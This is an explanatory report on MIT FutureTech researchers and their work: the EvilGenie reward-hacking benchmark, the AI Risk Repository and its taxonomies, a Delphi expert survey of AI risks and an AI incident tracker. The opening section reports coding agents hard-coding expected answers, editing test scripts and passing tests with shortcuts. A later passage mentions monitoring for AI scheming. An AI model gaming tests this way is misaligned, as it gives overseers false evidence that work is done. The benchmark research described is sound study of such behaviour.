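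Lynch's most direct contribution to AI safety is *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Companies such as Mechanize have to guard against this weakness in automatic graders. *EvilGenie* makes it easy for coding agents to cheat and then checks whether they do. Jonathan Gabor was at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

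They took 154 hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. For each one, the agent received a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, a set of test cases and a script to run them. The agent could read and change everything in the folder, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or rewrite the tests. The team secretly held back up to ten test cases per problem to catch programs that worked only on the visible ones. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the solutions, then reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

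On the 145 clearly stated problems, blatant cheating was rare. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote the answers into its code once, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so three times. Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script once, although its solution was correct. Claude Code also submitted 30 programs that used a shortcut to pass many of the tests without solving the general problem. Gabor and colleagues classed these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since a partial solution might be an honest best effort.

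The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but the jump suggests that agents cheat much more when an honest solution can't pass.

Language models were good at spotting the cheating. On the clearly stated problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The hidden tests added little, and three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed them too. However, the judges had only 12 confirmed cases to find. The team also did not review every solution the judges had cleared, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

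The May 2026 version added more models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear trend in cheating over time across all developers. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but this may only mean that they could solve these problems honestly and would cheat on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes EvilGenie as mainly a test of detection methods on single-step programming, and itself uses longer chains of tasks to study whether agents take shortcuts when honest solutions exist.

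Lynch and Gundlach have also worked on making models more capable. They wrote *SAGE* (2026) with Thompson and two of the group's undergraduates, Saraswathy Amjith and Michael Wang. It describes a training method in which one copy of a model sets a problem and another tries to solve it. The setter earns a reward only if it can answer its own problem and the solver can't, which pushes it towards problems that are difficult but possible. For programming problems, the method checks the answers by running the code, so no human has to write or mark anything. The method improved small models of 1 to 4 billion parameters by up to 10% on a standard mathematics test, and training on code alone also made them better at mathematics. Without the opposing copy, the improvement shrank by 40% to 70%.

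## Peter Slattery, Alexander Saeri and the AI Risk Initiative

Peter Slattery and Alexander Saeri came to FutureTech from behavioural science, and they had worked together in Australia before either joined MIT. Both were at BehaviourWorks Australia, a research centre at Monash University that studies how to change people's behaviour and advises governments on it. In 2019 they and the psychologist Michael Noetel founded Ready Research, a volunteer group that does research for people working on social problems. All three are now on the core team of the AI Risk Initiative.

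### From behaviour change to AI

Slattery received his doctorate in information systems from the University of New South Wales in 2016, with a thesis on how websites encourage people to volunteer and give to charity. He started at BehaviourWorks in late 2017, according to his LinkedIn profile, *Peter Slattery, PhD*, and worked inside two state government offices in Sydney, mostly on environmental behaviour. He decided he was not suited to government, and a year later he moved to quick reviews of existing research, which is much closer to his later work at MIT. In 2020 he started a survey of how people were responding to Covid-19, and Saeri also worked on it. The survey collected more than 50,000 responses, most of them Australian, and the state of Victoria paid for 21 rounds.

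Slattery was also an organiser in the effective altruism movement, which has a forum where FutureTech advertises its jobs. He helped set up Effective Altruism Australia, which raises money for programmes in poor countries, and ran local groups in Sydney and Ireland. He then spent ten months at the University of Queensland developing a course on skills for doing good.

Saeri took his doctorate in social psychology at the University of Queensland, with a 2015 thesis on collective action by outsiders, people who take sides in a conflict between groups they don't belong to. He joined BehaviourWorks in 2018 and studied how to spread behaviour-change programmes that work on a small scale. In May and June 2023 he was a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). His CSER profile describes his interest as working out "WHO needs to do WHAT differently" about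 global catastrophic risks. He later asked experts on AI much the same question.

Slattery began at MIT as an affiliate researcher, became a visiting researcher and then an affiliate again. When the Initiative's first product, the AI Risk Repository, came out in August 2024, MIT CSAIL introduced him as an "incoming postdoc" and "current project lead", while Forbes, as summarized by MIT News, called him a research affiliate. MIT CSAIL's *Peter Slattery* entry still listed him as a postdoctoral associate in December 2025. By April 2026, FutureTech listed him as a research scientist.

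In a job notice online in January 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative called Saeri its director and said the new senior researcher would report to him. In both March and November 2026, the Initiative listed Saeri as Project Director and Slattery as Engagement Lead.

These titles are mostly consistent, because the Repository is only one part of the Initiative. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Peter Slattery* profile credits him with leading the Repository project, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative writes that he "helps to lead" the whole Initiative. Slattery probably ran the work when it was a single database, and Saeri probably took charge as it grew into several projects, but neither man's profile gives a handover date.

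### How the team built the Repository

People who write about AI risk often use the same word for different things. "Privacy" can mean that a model shouldn't leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens should be free from government surveillance. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues tried to collect all the general classifications of AI risk and sort their contents under a common scheme.

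In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. These searches, together with citation searches and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 records. Two people screened the titles and abstracts with software that learns from each decision and moves the most promising records to the top, so they could stop long before the end. They might have missed one of the four papers they already knew to be essential, because the software had ranked it several thousand places down the list. They switched to a different model, and the paper came up within two records. After reading 91 documents in full, they kept 43.

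Five researchers then copied the risks from each document into a database, keeping the original wording as far as possible. To sort the risks, the team tried an existing classification on a sample and changed the categories wherever a risk did not fit, repeating this until the categories were stable. They went through this process twice, producing two taxonomies.

The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on how AI could become dangerous. It sorts each risk by who causes it (a human or an AI system), whether the result is intended, and whether it happens before or after the system is deployed. Each of the three has an "other" option for unclear cases. The Domain Taxonomy began as Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 classification of risks from language models. It sorts risks by the kind of harm into seven domains, such as privacy and security, and 24 subdomains.

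Suppose someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. The team would classify the cause as human, intentional and post-deployment. The harm involves both misinformation and malicious use, but the team files each risk only under its most relevant subdomain, here "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". If the model had instead made up the same story in reply to an honest question, the team would classify the cause as AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and file the risk under "False or misleading information".

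One person coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. This matters because the system is meant to give people a shared vocabulary.

The Repository opened with about 770 risks from 43 documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), three later updates added 31 documents and brought the total to over 1,700. The version of the paper published in the journal *Patterns* in 2026 gives 1,725. The team recorded the risks in each document separately, so the same risk can be counted many times in these totals.

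Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work. The Repository's best-documented commercial use is at Credo AI, an AI governance company, whose head of AI told the Initiative that the Repository had given them a starting point for their own list of risks. Australia's government cited it in a proposal for mandatory AI guardrails, according to the University of Queensland profile *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large panel of experts, has also cited it. The Initiative counts over 360 citations and 370,000 website users across all its work. Those figures are good evidence that people consult it, but weaker evidence that any government or company has acted differently as a result.

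### Does counting risks help?

A catalogue like this shows how often people have written about a risk, which may have little to do with how likely or serious it is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact.

A regulator who set priorities by how many documents mention a risk could neglect those that experts consider most severe. At launch, 63% of the documents mentioned unfair discrimination and only 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. When the Initiative later asked experts how severe each risk was, competitive dynamics tied for first place and unfair discrimination was not in the top five.

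The Repository is more useful as a checklist. On average, a document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and even the most thorough one at launch missed about 30% of the subdomains then in use. Someone checking a safety plan for gaps needs to see rarely mentioned risks as well as common ones. Two of the rarest are harm to AI systems, in 3% of documents, and risks from many AI agents interacting, in 7%, which the team added as a subdomain only after the launch. In 2024, Thompson described the Repository as a "comprehensive checklist" to start from, with a ranking by experts to follow.

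### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues published that ranking in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

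The experts rated the Repository's 24 subdomains. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

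Under business as usual, the average expert put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
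| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The experts seem to have thought ordinary policy could do a lot about an AI race but much less about energy use or lost jobs. But the study didn't specify any policies, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

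Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for an overall probability of catastrophe, so the study doesn't include one. The separate figures can't be added up, because eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. Treating the risks as independent gives an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but they are not independent. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a reckless race between developers could make both more likely. If most of the answers referred to the same disaster, the overall chance might be little higher than the largest single figure, about 21%.

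The definition of catastrophe may also make the percentages sound worse than they are. A $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. An expert thinking of fraud and one thinking of engineered pandemics could both answer 15% while having very different harms in mind.

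The choice of experts may also have skewed the ratings. The team wrote to people in its own database, asked them to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and let anyone volunteer on a public form. Of the 826 people whose invitations it could track, 163 took part. People who worry about AI risk are more likely to work on it, and to answer three rounds of questions about it. The experts also chose which risks they knew enough to rate, and specialists in a danger may well overrate it. Each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

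Many of the study's nearly 200 listed authors were also on its expert panel. They include Hans Gundlach, Simon Mylius and Stephen Casper, so some of the panellists had apparently worked with the people running the study.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases, and note that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they were considering a far worse event than the panel was, one that kills hundreds of millions of people. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the panel's estimates were too high, or by how much. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a general tendency to worry would raise all 24 estimates.

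Thompson took the percentages more literally. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), he called them "incredibly worrisome" and said the nuclear power or aviation industries would treat such risks as intolerable. Those industries can check their estimates against decades of accident records, which the panel could not do for most of these risks.

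The experts also judged who should act, which is close to Saeri's old question. They held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, and thought users and the public were most exposed. Slattery concluded that laws and treaties may be necessary, because developers in a race have little reason to slow down on their own.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. The next step is to compare what companies do about each risk with how concerned the experts are about it. According to the OECD's profile *Peter Slattery*, this comparison is called the AI Risk Index and covers more than 200 developers, businesses and governance bodies. MIT CSAIL announced a very similar comparison when the Repository launched, and it was still pending in June 2026.

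### Simon Mylius and the AI Incident Tracker

Simon Mylius works on harm that AI has already caused. He is a chartered engineer who spent 13 years on safety-critical hydrogen and high-voltage systems for vehicles. In his Future of Life Institute profile, he describes that industry's safety methods as "mature and proven, yet largely absent from frontier AI development".

In early 2025 he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he applied one of those methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to advanced AI. Analysts use it to look for accidents that come from the way the parts of a system control each other, even when no part breaks. During the fellowship he also built the first AI Incident Tracker, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025).

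The Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can submit to, and uses a language model to classify them. In the 2025 version, the model first summarised each incident, listed the harms and assigned it a place in the Repository's two taxonomies. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each harm from the list of harms alone, because the commentary in the original reports had skewed its ratings. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents.

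By November 2026 the Tracker covered 1,600 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of them each year from 2021 to 2025. Reporting is voluntary, so some of the rise could be due to more people noticing and reporting AI scams.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the classifications, in which two researchers and eight language models each classified the same ten incidents. The two humans agreed only modestly about severity, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a model could match them without being very accurate. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the humans' level of agreement on all five classifications.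 But the team had written the new instructions to fix errors on those same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for the other 1,590. The team plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing.

Mylius's titles have changed even faster than Slattery's. OECD's *Simon Mylius* profile listed him as an affiliate researcher at FutureTech in January 2026. He was a Project Leader in March, MIT FutureTech's *Simon Mylius* page listed him as "AI Incident Pipeline Manager" in August, and he was a Senior Researcher by November. Throughout this time, he led the Tracker and a project to map AI laws and policies with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

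In *Simon Mylius*, Mylius also describes himself as a co-founder of Arcola AI, which is building a platform to detect AI harms as they emerge. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, Arcola AI's software now classifies the Tracker's incidents, so Mylius leads a university project that relies on his own company. He was also technical lead of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's Loss of Control Observatory, which monitors public sources for signs of AI systems scheming against their users or developers. The British government's AI Security Institute funded the Observatory.

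### Noetel, Graham, Grundy and those who left

Michael Noetel is an associate professor of psychology at the University of Queensland and an affiliate researcher at FutureTech. He is the corresponding author of both the Repository paper and the Delphi study, and he led the Delphi study's statistical analysis and wrote its first draft. He built a large survey of how Australians see AI, and chairs Effective Altruism Australia, which Slattery helped set up. The Initiative called him a research methods specialist in March 2026 and a senior researcher by May.

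Jess Graham has an honours degree in psychology from the University of Adelaide. She worked on a survey of Australians' priorities for AI regulation, then helped collect and code risks for the Repository. She is second author of the Delphi study and handled much of its software, data and analysis. In May 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Jess Graham* page listed her as a research officer at the University of Queensland, and by November she was a researcher there and at FutureTech.

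Kun Zhao of the core team also came from BehaviourWorks, where her fellowship began in 2018, according to The Conversation. The Initiative has hired through its founders' old network as well as through open advertisements and fellowships.

Emily Grundy, the paper's third author, helped to plan the Repository and to extract and analyse the risks. She was on the Initiative's alumni list by March 2026, and the Initiative gives no later job for her.

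The same is true of nearly everyone else who has left. The Initiative's biographies describe what people were doing when they worked with it, or before. Jamie Bernardi, a former collaborator, co-founded the AI safety education charity BlueDot Impact and had fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), but IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi* profile dates from about 2024, so these can't be counted as posts he took after leaving. Arjun Chidrawar, a former volunteer, is studying for a master's in finance at MIT, though he may have started it before he left. Will Fowler was an undergraduate at Tufts University when the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative paid for his work on the Tracker test. He was on the alumni list by November 2026, with no new post given.

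Several outside collaborators kept their existing jobs. James Dao and Soroush Pour were still at Harmony Intelligence, a company that tests AI systems for risks, when the 2026 version of the Repository paper appeared. Casper has continued to work with Slattery, and both contributed to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, February 2026). The Initiative lists only what Audrey Lorvo, Clelia Lacarriere and the other former MIT undergraduates studied and which projects they worked on.
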